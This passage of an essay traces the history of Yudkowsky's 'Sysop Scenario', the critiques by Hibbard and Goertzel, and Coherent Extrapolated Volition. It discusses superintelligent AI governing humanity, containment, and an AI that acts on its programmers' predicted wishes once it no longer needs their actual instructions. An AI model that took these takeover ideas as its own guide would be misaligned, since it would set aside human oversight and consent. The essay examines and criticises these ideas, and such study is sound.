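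A Sysop whose judgement has failed is a different case, because it would be badly placed to decide whether to step down, like a man who is losing his mind and has to decide whether to retire. Yudkowsky's reply removes the risk of a good mind being trapped in a bad job, but the remaining risk depends on the original design. The builders would have to create a mind whose values survive every change it later makes to itself.

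The programmers would also have to finish their work before they lost the ability to help. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky describes a "Bayesian Boundary", beyond which the AI understands its programmers so well that it can predict anything they would tell it, so their words give it no new information. It would follow any instruction they would have given for valid reasons, whether or not they actually gave it. Yudkowsky expected almost all the special safeguards to have broken down by that stage. This did not alarm him, because the safeguards exist to compensate for mistakes that a superintelligence should no longer make.

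Yudkowsky hoped the project would first reach "absolute supersaturation", a state in which nothing further the programmers could do would make the AI significantly more likely to be Friendly, and no feasible test would be expected to find a lingering, potentially catastrophic error. But a fault can be too subtle for any feasible test to find. He wrote that he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" while an AI held back from a hard takeoff so that its programmers could catch up.

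The best reason to expect the risk to fall is his requirement that a "truly perfect" Friendly AI do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. An AI that could correct its makers' mistakes might also correct its own, and so have fewer over time. But it could correct them only while it could still recognise them as mistakes.

Yudkowsky had another possible answer to Fehlinger, which he had given den Otter a year earlier. Java programs run inside a software container that keeps them away from the rest of the computer. He thought that a small Power should be able to build a container that even a big Power could not break out of. Containers built by humans leak because humans make mistakes, which he blamed partly on a short-term memory that holds only about four items. If he was right, the Sysop could hold its clients securely without being more intelligent than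 they were. In his opening message six days before, he had said that the Sysop had to stay ahead of an upgraded den Otter. But a less intelligent Sysop might not notice when one brilliant client was deceiving another, and would then enforce agreements that nobody had validly consented to.

The SL4 thread *One or more AIs??*, from May 2004, contains a design for the course correction that Fehlinger wanted. A contributor imagined four Friendly AIs in close communication. One makes an "enhancement" to itself that proves catastrophic for humanity in very odd circumstances. The other three see the danger because they have not made the change, and they outvote the first AI, which then undoes it. A single mind could not be corrected this way. A group can be, but only if the faulty AI still accepts the vote and the others have resisted copying a change that looked like an improvement.

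### Who has the right to build it

All these arguments are about whether a Sysop would be safe. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard was more concerned with who would control the AI's values. His *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) accused the Singularity Institute of ignoring politics. He argued that individual researchers might make the breakthroughs, but the most powerful AIs would run on "$5,000,000,000 computers" owned by corporations and governments. Corporations would give their AIs the goal of profit, and governments would give theirs the goal of military and political power. He thought only a strong public movement could force them to protect everyone's interests, through regulation and an agency to monitor AI development.

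Hibbard quoted Yudkowsky as predicting that any regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable", and as hoping that the most advanced projects would have the brightest and therefore most capable researchers. Hibbard wrote that history shows the danger of trusting individuals' good intentions. He also complained that the Institute's guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without rigorous definitions, so a wealthy organisation could define them to suit itself.

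He could have found more support in *Creating Friendly AI*. If a project found itself in the middle of a hard takeoff before the public was ready, Yudkowsky wanted it to call the Institute's "Friendship Evangelist", who should then tell nobody else, not even Yudkowsky, because the news might cause a worldwide panic.

Yudkowsky replied the next day that "there is nothing to fight over". He argued that no civilisation, like no single person, should impose its values on the next billion years. Women and black Americans had been shut out of voting at the start of the twentieth century, and he thought later generations would probably find his own generation just as barbaric. A Friendly AI therefore had to be able to improve morally. He also argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI any set of values would know how to give it values that represented humanity. He was more afraid of people who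 did not know how, and said that those who fought over an AI's values were only fighting over "who gets to commit suicide".

This was consistent with his earlier arguments on the Extropians list. On 14 March 2000 he said he wanted complete consensus, not rival organisations, because the choice was "not a matter of decision but of perception". If that is true, people who disagree need better information, and politics would do little to settle the disagreement.

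Yudkowsky thought that Hibbard's proposals depended on six assumptions about AI, all of which he rejected:

- AIs are tools that amplify their users' short-term goals.
- Their power is proportional to their hardware, and everyone has roughly the same theory.
- They arrive gradually, with no hard takeoff and no "first" AI.
- Anyone can give an AI any morality they like.
- Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe.
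- The design involves choices that affect society and that officials can understand, and fighting over them is worth more than leaving them to the most competent builders.

He conceded that for AIs incapable of rapid self-improvement, these might be matters of "ordinary politics".

Hibbard was right about ownership, since rich companies with enormous computers built the leading AI systems of the 2020s, but that does not show whether a hard takeoff is possible. The last assumption matters most for the Sysop, and Yudkowsky's position on it is hard to accept. Someone has to decide who counts as a citizen and who owns the Solar System, and any answer favours some people over others. Even if the AI follows a procedure meant to be fair, people can still dispute which procedure is fair.

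Yudkowsky trusted the builders of a Friendly AI more than his own theory of human motives justifies. He argued that nobody could create a Friendly AI without deeply understanding the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. He thought such a person could find a way to cooperate in almost any real situation. But people can understand the game perfectly and still betray each other, and in the standard analysis, betrayal is the rational choice in a single round. If evolution made humans sincere in seeking power and selfish in using it, he should have worried most about the builders.

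Neither man mentioned the Sysop in this exchange. Hibbard was criticising the Institute's theory of Friendly AI as a whole, and Yudkowsky had said a year earlier that he no longer talked about the scenario. But the objection applies more strongly to a Sysop. Hibbard compared AI regulation to the rules for cars and household chemicals. A regulator can recall a faulty car, but no agency could recall a Sysop, so any public control would have to come before it existed.

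Hibbard later accused the Institute's side of "contempt for the democratic process" and said that the debate reminded him of arguing with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. He did draft an enforceable regulation at the Institute's request. In 2005 he extended his criticism to Yudkowsky's next proposal.

### AI Buddha and AI Big Brother

Nine months after Hibbard's critique, Goertzel's *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004) compared two kinds of AI that might guide humanity through a fundamental change in the nature of life and mind. His "AI Buddha" would improve itself without limit and follow a principle he called Voluntary Joyous Growth, that of maximising happiness, growth and choice together. His "AI Big Brother", or "Singularity Steward", would be only somewhat more intelligent than humans and would keep the world largely as it was. It would search surveillance data for people developing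 dangerous technologies, and might scan their brains for such plans. In extreme cases, it might alter the minds of rebellious AI researchers.

Goertzel did not discuss the Sysop in the essay, and it does not match either of his options.

| | Sysop (2001) | Singularity Steward | AI Buddha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Superintelligent | Somewhat above human | Superintelligent, with no set limit |
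| Self-improvement | Yes | Only against an outside threat | Yes |
| What it prevents | Violations of a citizen's volition | Dangerous technologies | No fixed list |
| Personal choice | Protected by its main rule | Limited where humanity's survival is at risk | Weighed against happiness and growth |

The Sysop would keep the peace like the Steward and be free to grow like the Buddha. The Steward would also allow something like Sysop skins, since Goertzel imagined an Earth of small city-states where like-minded people lived as they chose. But Yudkowsky had called altering people's minds to stop forbidden thoughts "pure evil". The Buddha might override a person whom a Sysop would protect, because when two wills conflict it favors the choice that leads to more happiness and growth.

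The Steward also avoids Fehlinger's problem, but it does so by limiting its clients' growth. It does not need to change because it stops anyone from becoming more intelligent than it is. No controller can stay fixed and still out-think clients who grow without limit, so the Sysop, which allows that growth, has to change.

Goertzel's main complaint about Friendly AI was that "humaneness", Yudkowsky's name for what humans at their best wish they were, was too messy to survive repeated self-modification. He thought a more abstract principle, such as Voluntary Joyous Growth, had a better chance. He offered this as an intuition and hoped to test it on simple self-modifying AIs. He was closer to Yudkowsky on corruption. He thought an AI would probably lust for power only if a programmer deliberately built that in, although it might then be very hard to remove.

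Yudkowsky had read a draft and felt that it did not do his theory justice, so Goertzel directed his criticism at a similar view he called "Humane AI". Part of his criticism directly answers the claim that there is nothing to fight over. What counts as humane might depend on the method used to combine different people's wishes, and somebody has to choose that method. Goertzel observed that most people seem to regard belief in God as a good part of human nature. He considered it his ethical duty to keep that belief out of any AI, but a believer able to build one might feel a duty to include it.

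Goertzel was also less confident in the builders than Yudkowsky was. He wrote that a Steward would most likely come from "some particular power bloc" pursuing its own interests, unless politics improved worldwide or a small group with good intentions got there first. He doubted that anyone could guarantee people the option of living on Earth as before. The builders could therefore lie about the risk, go ahead against most people's will, or persuade people to accept the risk, which was the option he chose. He was unsure about the American-style democratic process that Hibbard wanted, but he did not want one person or a tiny research team to decide either.

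Even a worldwide vote could not have approved the Sysop itself, because no project could promise a Sysop in advance. Voters could have agreed only to the AI and to whatever it decided.

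## What coherent extrapolated volition kept and changed

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is the proposal that an AI should act on the wishes humanity would agree on if people knew more and thought better. Yudkowsky (2004) wrote *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* in May and expected the account to be out of date by late June. He later added a note that it was out of date after two days.

"Coherent Extrapolated Volition" covers only one part of the problem of Friendly AI, which is choosing what the AI should do. The builders must also keep the AI's goal stable while it rewrites itself, and they must find a way to specify a goal without accidentally killing everyone. An AI that learned to make humans smile, for example, might fill the Solar System with tiny smiley faces. Yudkowsky thought avoiding this kind of accident was the hardest part, and choosing something good for the AI to do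 was somewhat easier. Like the Sysop Scenario, CEV assumes that somebody has solved the technical problems.

### A decision and a volition

Suppose Fred has to choose between two closed boxes, A and B, and wants the diamond that is in one of them. He guesses that it is in A and asks for A, but it is in B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is to take A, but his volition is to have B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

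A helpful person who knew the diamond was in box B could advise Fred to ask for B, open both boxes for him, hand him B, secretly move the diamond into A, or let him learn from his mistake. The distinction between decision and volition explains only why giving Fred an empty box because he asked for it is not much help, not which of these options is best.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons why it would be wrong to give Fred box A. Fred would be disappointed, he would later wish he had chosen box B, and he would have chosen B if he had known the diamond was there. These tests give the same answer about the diamond, but they can give different answers in other cases. If someone secretly gave Fred an addictive drug, he might be delighted and never regret it, even though he would have refused it if he had known what it was. CEV starts from what people would choose with better knowledge, so it should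 rule out giving him the drug.

The Sysop of 2001 would have treated Fred differently. Yudkowsky said then that it would do whatever people asked, unless they asked for something like killing another person, taking more than their share of the Solar System, or uploading someone against their will. A Sysop would probably warn Fred that box A was empty, but if he still insisted on it, none of these rules would give it a reason to refuse.

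In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky still wants people to respect each other's choices about their own lives. He argues that people are bad at predicting what their friends would want, and too ready to interfere for their friends' own good. If Fred has heard the argument against his choice and still disagrees, he should be left to decide. But Yudkowsky holds very powerful helpers to a different standard. If a genie tries to explain that Fred's wish is dangerous, Fred tells it to stop talking back, and the wish kills him, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between granting the wish and shooting Fred. A Sysop that carried out every request that harmed nobody else would be much like this genie.

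### Extrapolating a person

Extrapolating a volition means predicting what a person would want under better conditions, and Yudkowsky names four such conditions. The diamond example illustrates one of these, "knew more". Another, "thought faster", also covers thinking better. His example is someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would see after another week's thought that three ropes and a teddy bear were enough.

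Yudkowsky's phrase "were more the people we wished we were" also covers people's wishes about what sort of people to be. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve, saying that Steve hurts others and somebody has to stop him. An AI examining Fred's mind finds that he simply hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes one day to hate nobody. The AI predicts that with less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so it does not count the murder as part of his volition.

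A Sysop would stop Fred from murdering Steve without looking into Fred's motives, because Steve has not agreed to die. In the 2004 example, Yudkowsky asks only whether killing Steve would help Fred. He adds that he would refuse to kill Steve in any case, but his definition of volition does not protect Steve. Under CEV, Steve's protection has to come from what people in general would want.

The remaining condition, "had grown up farther together", accounts for how people change one another's minds. Predicting how each person would develop alone would miss the arguments and friendships that make people kinder. The AI would have to predict some of these interactions too, though Yudkowsky thought humanity might want it to ignore certain influences, such as the most appealing trash television.

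He suggested three rough measures of how far to trust such a prediction. Spread is unpredictability, as when there is a 30 percent chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want the banana if they got it but would complain if they did not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as they are now. At a short distance they would readily agree, at a medium distance they would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious, and at a long distance they would not understand it at all.

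Fred's wish for box B is a short-distance extrapolation, and his rejection of the murder is a medium-distance one. Extrapolating what he would want a Friendly AI's code to look like is much harder, because Yudkowsky makes him a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence. He would need years of teaching, and slightly different histories would probably lead him to write different AIs. Yet even today's Fred would not want an AI that turned the Solar System into paperclips. An AI may therefore be able to predict which disasters people would reject even when it cannot predict exactly what they would choose.

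### Agreement among everyone

The AI would then look for coherence, which is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated volitions without strong opposition from others. Clear and strongly held wishes would count for more than weak or muddled ones. Yudkowsky writes that a minor, muddled preference of 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 percent, but he gives no formula for weighing them.

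Yudkowsky expected hatreds to cancel out and wishes for everyone's good to add up. In his example, the mutual hatred of Catholics and Protestants in Belfast would cancel out, while the wishes of Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, would reinforce one another "like the photons in a laser". He also expected better knowledge to remove disagreements that rest on factual mistakes.

Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, objected that an AI can predict only a range of possible futures, and that no single collective volition may hold for all of them. Yudkowsky had allowed for some of this. He wanted the AI to leave options open where humanity's course is unpredictable, and he thought it might be enough for the AI to be 99 percent confident that between 78 and 82 percent of people would agree with a proposal. In an example from Arbital's later explanatory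 article, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a Friendly AI should stop a paperclip-making AI from eating people, because nearly everyone should agree in not wanting that, but it should not interfere with their choice of pizza toppings.

An AI can easily leave people alone about pizza toppings, but this is harder with the ownership of the Solar System, because if the AI does nothing, whoever gets there first decides who owns it. Hibbard also pointed out that an AI that finds no agreement and gives up does nothing to stop other groups from building superintelligences, which was one of the dangers the Sysop was supposed to remove. Yudkowsky required the attempt to fail "visibly and safely" if humanity's volition proved too chaotic to extrapolate. Such a failure would do no harm itself, but people would still need another plan.

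### Preventing and steering

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to be slow to say "yes" and to listen carefully for "no". Steering people into one narrow outcome takes away far more of their options than preventing one does.

Information theory measures in bits how much a choice narrows the possibilities. Given 1,000 equally likely futures, forbidding one takes log₂(1000/999), or about 0.0014 bits of influence. Requiring one takes log₂(1000), or about 10 bits, which is roughly 7,000 times as much. Yudkowsky therefore asked for more agreement before the AI steered people towards a narrow outcome than before it ruled one out.

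The case for caution is stronger when people's predicted wishes are far from what they want or understand now. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that humanity's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. Yudkowsky thought this might be a poor reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. Protecting the cheesecakes does little harm if the prediction is wrong, and it leaves people with something they will want if the prediction is right.

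Hibbard recognised the idea, since he had proposed that an AI should give unhappiness more weight than happiness. The Sysop's rule takes the same bias further, because one person's refusal blocks anything that others want to do to him. Under CEV, that person's refusal is only a small part of what humanity wants.

Yudkowsky soon decided that the AI should not necessarily begin with these rules about agreement, though humanity might adopt them later. The rules might force people to compromise even when they wanted to replace the programmers' first procedure with a better one, and he thought a requirement to compromise would be almost impossible to remove if removing it also required compromise. He left the earlier version in the paper to show that he was still working on the problem.

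### A procedure that can replace itself

Yudkowsky calls CEV an initial dynamic, a procedure that the programmers start and that may then replace itself. He hoped it would be good enough to answer a very general request: "Write a piece of code that humanity wants to run." The result might be a superintelligence, a constitution or a way of making laws, and it might not involve extrapolating anyone's volition.

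In a message to the SL4 list on 12 June 2004, Yudkowsky explained that the AI would try to determine what extrapolated humanity would decide, not only what humanity would want. An AI that aimed to satisfy people's wants might alter people to make them easier to satisfy. The AI he had in mind would have no such separate goal, because it would treat its own decisions as an approximation of humanity's.

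In 2004 Yudkowsky wrote that if this approximation worked correctly, the AI's existence would be "transparent", meaning that there would be no separate will to notice. He had used the same word in March 2001 for the Sysop's presence in all matter, but only to mean that people would not notice it. The approximation could still be wrong, and people would then have to live with the error.

The paper also describes what life under CEV might be like, which Yudkowsky calls a "Nice Place to Live". He admitted that while writing he had confused this picture with the initial dynamic, the process that the programmers would start. The Sysop Scenario is closest to the Nice Place to Live, because it was never something for the programmers to start. In December 2001 Yudkowsky called it "a *prediction*, not a *decision*". The closest counterpart to the initial dynamic is the definition of Friendliness in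 *Creating Friendly AI*.

### What carried over

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) does not contain the word "Sysop," so any direct link between the two proposals is an inference. Yudkowsky does credit Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, writing that he started thinking about "volitional models of Friendliness" when he read it and joking that people can blame Egan for the next billion years.

Yudkowsky's 2001 discussion of the Sysop begins with the same novel. He wrote there that volition would probably be "the dominant force" in the scenario, perhaps playing the role that gravity plays now. So the Sysop was probably a step between the novel and CEV.

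Yudkowsky came closer to mentioning the Sysop when he answered Christian Rovner, a libertarian who disliked the idea that a majority might coerce individuals. He wrote that he used to be a "protected memory" libertarian, "ruling out even the smallest nonconsensual touch", but was no longer sure of that strict rule. Protected memory is the operating system feature that stops one program from overwriting another's data, and in 2001 he had compared a person's living space under the Sysop to a memory partition. He did not say in his answer that he was thinking of the Sysop, but he very probably was.

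The collective side of CEV comes from a different part of *Creating Friendly AI*, where Yudkowsky imagined laying the preferences of all humans on top of one another. Selfish preferences mostly cancel out, because each person favours someone different, while altruistic ones add up. He compared this to the difference between ordinary light and a laser, an image he used again in 2004.

He also proposed settling basic questions of fairness by majority. If a boy wants a whole candy bar and a girl thinks they should have half each, giving him three-quarters would not be a fair compromise. If 95 percent of humanity agrees that equal shares are fair, the result is the same even if each of the other 5 percent wants the entire Solar System. The AI would respect individual volition while it worked towards this shared standard.

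Yudkowsky had already made humanity as a whole the final standard in 2001. In June 2002 he complained that people kept confusing the "particular speculation" of the Sysop with the basic principles of Friendly AI. Coherent extrapolated volition is mainly a revision of those principles, but its picture of a Nice Place to Live resembles the Sysop scenario in several ways.

Coherent extrapolated volition most clearly resembles the Sysop Scenario in its background rules. Yudkowsky thought humanity should choose a small set of universal rules, "not optimize every detail of individual lives". People would experience these rules as the behaviour of nature, not as legal regulations. His example of a present rule, which he wanted to abolish, is that people grow old, weaken and die. He thought people should be able to predict how the new rules work and learn all of them in a reasonable time, which would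 make the future easier to understand than any modern legal system.

The Sysop's ban on hurting people without their consent was a rule of this kind, and Yudkowsky had discussed it in December 2001 alongside possible changes to the laws of physics. Requiring learnable rules would also address Emlyn's complaint that nobody knew what the Sysop would forbid, provided a few simple rules could define consent. Yudkowsky does not connect the two sets of rules in the paper, so their similarity is the only evidence here that the later rules came from the earlier ones.

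Both proposals also limit what the AI does for people. Yudkowsky guessed that humanity would want CEV to provide "emergency first aid" and not to decide humanity's future. The AI would look for measures that were good enough across the range of what people might want, without seeking the best. He thought even showing people the AI's reasoning would hurt them, because they ought to invent their own philosophies. When Samantha Atkins asked why humanity should not improve itself instead, he answered that CEV could give it "a breathing space to grow up".

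Yudkowsky still had this picture in late 2008, during the exchange that became Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he imagined a superintelligence that would set up a world with better rules, fade into the background like the laws of nature, and vanish when people no longer needed it. But he said he was "barred from programming" any of this directly into a Friendly AI, because it was only his own opinion. Hanson replied that many people would still see the attempt to build such an AI as "an act of war against them".

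CEV also inherited the Sysop's risk of creating new people inside its predictions if it predicted real people in enough detail. Yudkowsky answered that simpler models without consciousness might predict what a whole population would agree on, even if they could not reliably predict one individual. This makes the problem easier for CEV than for a Sysop, which has to judge whether a particular person consents to a particular act. He still worried that using only such models could bias the results, especially about which simulations are conscious, and told readers to ask him again in a year.

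### What changed

| | Sysop Scenario (2001) | CEV (2004) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the rules | The AI's own reasoning about Friendliness | What extrapolated humanity would decide |
| Protected party | Each citizen | Humanity jointly, and individuals as far as humanity would choose |
| Reversibility | The Sysop can give up its role if it thinks that best | The procedure can rewrite or end itself, though its successor might make some rules permanent |
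| Programmers' role | Build a mind that can correct their moral mistakes | Choose the starting procedure, which they may stop but not steer |

The change in whom the system protects has the largest consequences. A Sysop would refuse to upload anyone against their will, but in 2004 Yudkowsky wrote, "Maybe everyone will be uploaded whether they like it or not." He also suggested that humanity might abandon private property, on which the Sysop's permission layer depended. He was arguing that even a very good future is bound to contain something that would horrify people today, much as the America of 2000 would have horrified the Americans of 1800, and was not recommending either change.

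Coherent extrapolated volition could permit even a hell polis. Yudkowsky imagined that only 20 percent of people would care about fairness when the AI extrapolated their volitions. The other 80 percent might then approve a rule letting anyone with computing power use it as they like, including to create innocent minds and torture them. The rule would not hurt the people who voted for it. Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility", but he would not alter the procedure to exclude it, because he might make a mistake and would be putting his own judgement above humanity's. Three years earlier, preventing this kind of torture had been one of his two main reasons for expecting a Sysop.

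The victims would have no vote, because the AI extrapolates only the humans who exist when it starts. A Sysop would protect artificial minds as citizens from the moment they existed, whereas under CEV, extrapolated humanity would decide whether to extend citizenship to anyone else, such as chimpanzees.

The danger to individuals also depends on how the AI combines people's wishes. According to the Arbital article, a small group that strongly opposes cruelty to animals should be able to prevent it, since few people would gain much from the cruelty. But in a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted Thomas Cederborg's warning about a method in which people bargain and a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if they fail to agree. Suppose that 1 percent of people want to put everyone else in a hell 100 times as bad as heaven is good, and that any other dictator would build heaven. If heaven is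 worth 1, failing to agree has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100), or −0.01, for an ordinary person. That is worse than getting nothing, so the 1 percent could demand the entire future in exchange for not building hell. They could not threaten a Sysop's citizens this way, because those citizens are safe whether or not they bargain.

CEV should make a bad rule easier to remove. A Sysop could give up its role, as Yudkowsky had said in 2001, but its citizens could only try to persuade it. Under CEV, if people will predictably object to a rule later, "the rules change now". Yudkowsky expected direct voting to take over as people became wiser and their actual decisions came to match their volitions.

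Until then the votes belong to extrapolated people, who might overrule the living ones. Yudkowsky guessed that the successor to the initial dynamic would have a Bill of Rights, which might bind humanity permanently, even if people later changed their minds. He would not write one into the initial dynamic because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. He also refused to start from a rule that protected each individual's volition, since humanity could move from a joint procedure to an individual one but not back.

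Hibbard complained that CEV assumes a "final" state of human history. Yudkowsky mostly used "final" for a procedure that would no longer rewrite itself, and people could keep changing under it. Hibbard's complaint applies better to the Bill of Rights, because a permanent rule would be final.

The programmers would have to choose a question and a way of computing the answer. They could stop the AI before the final decision to let it run, or appoint a Last Judge who could do so, but they could not adjust the outcome. Yudkowsky would allow them perhaps three attempts, and he thought programmers who needed more were incompetent even if they saved humanity. A free choice among three outcomes would give them log₂(3), or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future, while sixteen attempts would give them 4 bits.

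That calculation leaves out the programmers' influence in choosing the starting procedure. Goertzel had objected that what counts as humane might depend on how someone combines people's wishes, and Yudkowsky accepted a similar point. He wrote that different reasonable definitions of volition might lead to different end points, each best by its own standard, and that the programmers' choice could then affect everything that followed. He would accept any of these end points as long as it was a nice place to live.

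## Why Yudkowsky set the scenario aside

Yudkowsky stopped defending the Sysop Scenario before publishing any reason to think it was wrong. In December 2001 Bradbury contrasted a future in which everyone evolves as fast as they choose with one in which they depend on an "overlord" who may or may not grant favours. Yudkowsky replied on 6 December, partly in capital letters, that the scenario had nothing to do with the Singularity, the Singularity Institute or Friendly AI, and ended, "Consider the Sysop Scenario junked."

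Yudkowsky set the scenario aside because he could not explain it to "a substantial minority of human beings", including some senior Extropians. He compared the problem to an optical illusion, in which a few visual cues make people see a shape that isn't there. He thought that people who were told about one very powerful mind would picture a tribal chief, however many lectures they had heard about nonhuman minds. Bradbury's talk of favours was an example, because it assumed that the Sysop might refuse.

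Six minutes later Yudkowsky forwarded his SL4 defence of the scenario to the same list. In it he argued that unrestricted technology for everyone might turn out to be harmless, "But if not, we know what to do about it." He would probably not have sent this if he had decided that the idea was false. In December 2001 he was giving up on persuading people, and he had also concluded that they could discuss whether to create a superintelligence without describing what would come afterwards.

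Yudkowsky argued against the scenario's content in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He does not mention the Sysop there, but he argues against starting an AI with the kind of rule a Sysop would enforce. Only some of these arguments also count against the Sysop itself.

### The one-way hatch

In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky considers an AI that follows each person's own extrapolated volition and ignores everyone else's. Anyone who wanted to be influenced by the majority could choose that for themselves. He thought this might be a good arrangement to end up with but a bad one to start with.

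Under individual rule, each person's volition governs that person's affairs, but the programmers would have to write the rules for who counts as a person and what happens when two people's wishes conflict. Nobody could change those rules afterwards, because a change would affect everyone and no individual has authority over everyone. Any mistake would therefore be permanent. A collective procedure can rewrite all of its own rules and can choose to adopt individual rule. Yudkowsky called this "a one-way hatch", and said that if the hatch opened the other way he would start with individual rule instead.

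One could let people change the rules by unanimous consent, but with six billion people this would almost never work. Even if each person independently had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refused would be about 0.25 percent. Requiring only 95 percent makes change possible, but it lets that majority overrule everyone else, so the arrangement becomes partly collective. Yudkowsky is right that a purely individual procedure cannot correct itself.

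Mixed designs are still possible, such as one that protects each person from the start and lets a very large majority change the protection. Yudkowsky's early rules requiring strong agreement, which he had moved out of the initial dynamic, were a little like this.

A collective start can also lead to something permanent. An extrapolated majority might take away everyone else's vote, or allow people to torture minds they had created, and the victims could not undo it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fixed individual rule has a 70 percent chance of being right and leading to a future worth 1, and otherwise leaves humanity with a future worth 0.5. Its expected value is 0.85. Suppose a collective start leads to a future worth 1 in 95 percent of cases. If the other 5 percent are worth nothing, its expected value is higher, at 0.95. If they contain enough torture to be worth −2, the two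 options are equal, and if they are any worse, the individual rule is better. The one-way argument is strong if the worst collective outcome is merely disappointing.

The argument does not apply very well to the Sysop of 2001, which could give up its role if it decided that its rule was a mistake, although its citizens could not end that rule themselves. The argument applies to programmers who make the Sysop's rule permanent, and *Creating Friendly AI* had already told them not to.

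Yudkowsky also had more practical reasons for keeping attractive rules out of the first version of the code. Extra rules are harder to program and more likely to contain errors, and a good procedure can work them out itself. He also complained that they are too much fun to speculate about. To discourage this, he announced that SL4 members would have to donate to the Singularity Institute before arguing about what CEV would do, at $10 for 48 hours or $1,000 for a pass until the Singularity. This may have been partly a response to watching two mailing lists argue for years over ten kilobytes of text about the Sysop.

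### Writing in rights

A list of rights would be the obvious way to protect people from a majority, but a correct list is hard to write. Yudkowsky guessed that he would get at least three in ten rights wrong. If each right independently had a 70 percent chance of being correct, all ten would be correct less than 3 percent of the time.

The Sysop depends on definitions of a citizen, consent and property as well as its one main rule, so its chances are worse than they would be if it needed only the rule. If the rule and the three definitions each have an independent 70 percent chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is about 24 percent.

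Yudkowsky thought a short list of human values would fail even if every item on it were correct. He represents human values as a sum of terms, U₁ + U₂ + U₃ and so on up to U₂₄₅, with one term for each human drive. If programmers try to copy the first ten into an AI, they will get approximations, V₁ to V₁₀, and the AI will give no weight to the other 235. His example of this failure is *With Folded Hands*, Jack Williamson's story about robots that protect people from all harm and leave them no liberty.

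This is a good reason not to tell an AI to maximise ten things, because the AI would sacrifice everything else for slightly more of them. But it is a weaker objection to a Sysop, which would enforce a limit and leave people to look after the other 235 terms themselves.

Yudkowsky also thought that programmers who wrote in their own list would be taking over the world, even if the list was good. He asks the reader to imagine al-Qaeda programmers who have solved every technical problem of Friendly AI and are afraid of making a mistake that later Muslims will regret. One of them asks what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew who was writing a superintelligence. He would ignore them if they told him to obey the Qur'an, so they need advice that he would also want them to follow. Yudkowsky thinks they would tell the American to distrust his present opinions, extrapolate what he would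 think if he knew more, and include the whole world in the extrapolation, and Yudkowsky takes this advice himself.

The thought experiment rules out religious commandments and most political programmes, but it may not rule out a right to be left alone. The terrorists might well ask an American programmer for that right, and he might ask them for it too. They would dislike that it also protected women, whom they want to subordinate to men. But people who do not know whose values will win have a good reason to want protection from the winner, so a basic guarantee for individuals might pass Yudkowsky's test.

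Yudkowsky also admitted that "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." Programmers impose less on people by choosing CEV than by choosing ten rights, but nobody has agreed to CEV either. He joked about this when he announced the paper under its first title, *Collective Volition*. Foresight Institute's *Update to Friendly AI theory* (2004) quotes him as saying that if he heard no objections before the Singularity, he would assume the entire human species was okay with it.

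### Protected memory and infants

Yudkowsky had once been much surer that nobody should affect anyone else without consent. In February 1999 he defined freedom as "the ability to make choices based on knowledge", and wrote that a government violates it by forcing him to serve ends that a small group of other people think right. He argued that freer societies prosper because they base more of their choices on knowledge.

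By 2004 Yudkowsky no longer trusted the strict "protected memory" rule, which he told Rovner he used to hold. He now thought that people's unchosen effects on one another are a deep part of human life, and that abolishing them would destroy much of human nature, including parts he admired. He thought having to worry a little about what the rest of humanity might do could be better than "holing up in a cave forever without fear". He told Rovner to call him "a neanderthal conservative" and advised humanity to change slowly.

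Apart from the care of infants, Yudkowsky gives few examples of the nonconsensual effects he wanted to keep. Criticism, rivalry and unrequited love affect people who have not agreed to them, but a Sysop would have allowed these because none involves handling somebody else's property. It might have stopped a man from pulling a stranger out of the path of a car, though it could probably have inferred the stranger's consent. The "protected memory" remark is good evidence that Yudkowsky had lost confidence in the Sysop's rule, but as an argument against the rule it depends on the example of infant care.

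A six-month-old does not want to become an adult. Yudkowsky wrote that the idea that infants are destined to grow up comes from their genes and their parents, not from their own minds. An AI that followed only an infant's volition might therefore make the infant more capable without ever making it human, producing what he called an "autistic super-infant". Similarly, an AI that extrapolated the volition of someone with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease in isolation might find that the person does not want what others would call rescue.

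Yudkowsky considered this "following philosophy off a cliff", though he conceded that people in the thirty-second century might see nothing wrong with it. Humanity might instead agree on a range of acceptable starting minds and require any other mind to grow into one of them, much as a six-year-old would have to become an eighteen-year-old before deciding what to be next.

An infant alive at the transition would presumably be a citizen and own a six-billionth of the Solar System, but its parents would alter its brain every day without its permission. The Sysop would have to forbid upbringing or let somebody else consent for the infant. It could try the "consent-in-potentia" of 2001 and ask what the infant would say once it had grown up. But the adult and the super-infant would probably give different answers, and the Sysop could not determine from the infant's present volition which of them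 to ask.

The case of children shows that respect for volition cannot be the only rule, because somebody has to decide what a child ought to be able to become. This does not refute individual rights, since most defenders of liberty make an exception for children, as John Stuart Mill did in *On Liberty*.

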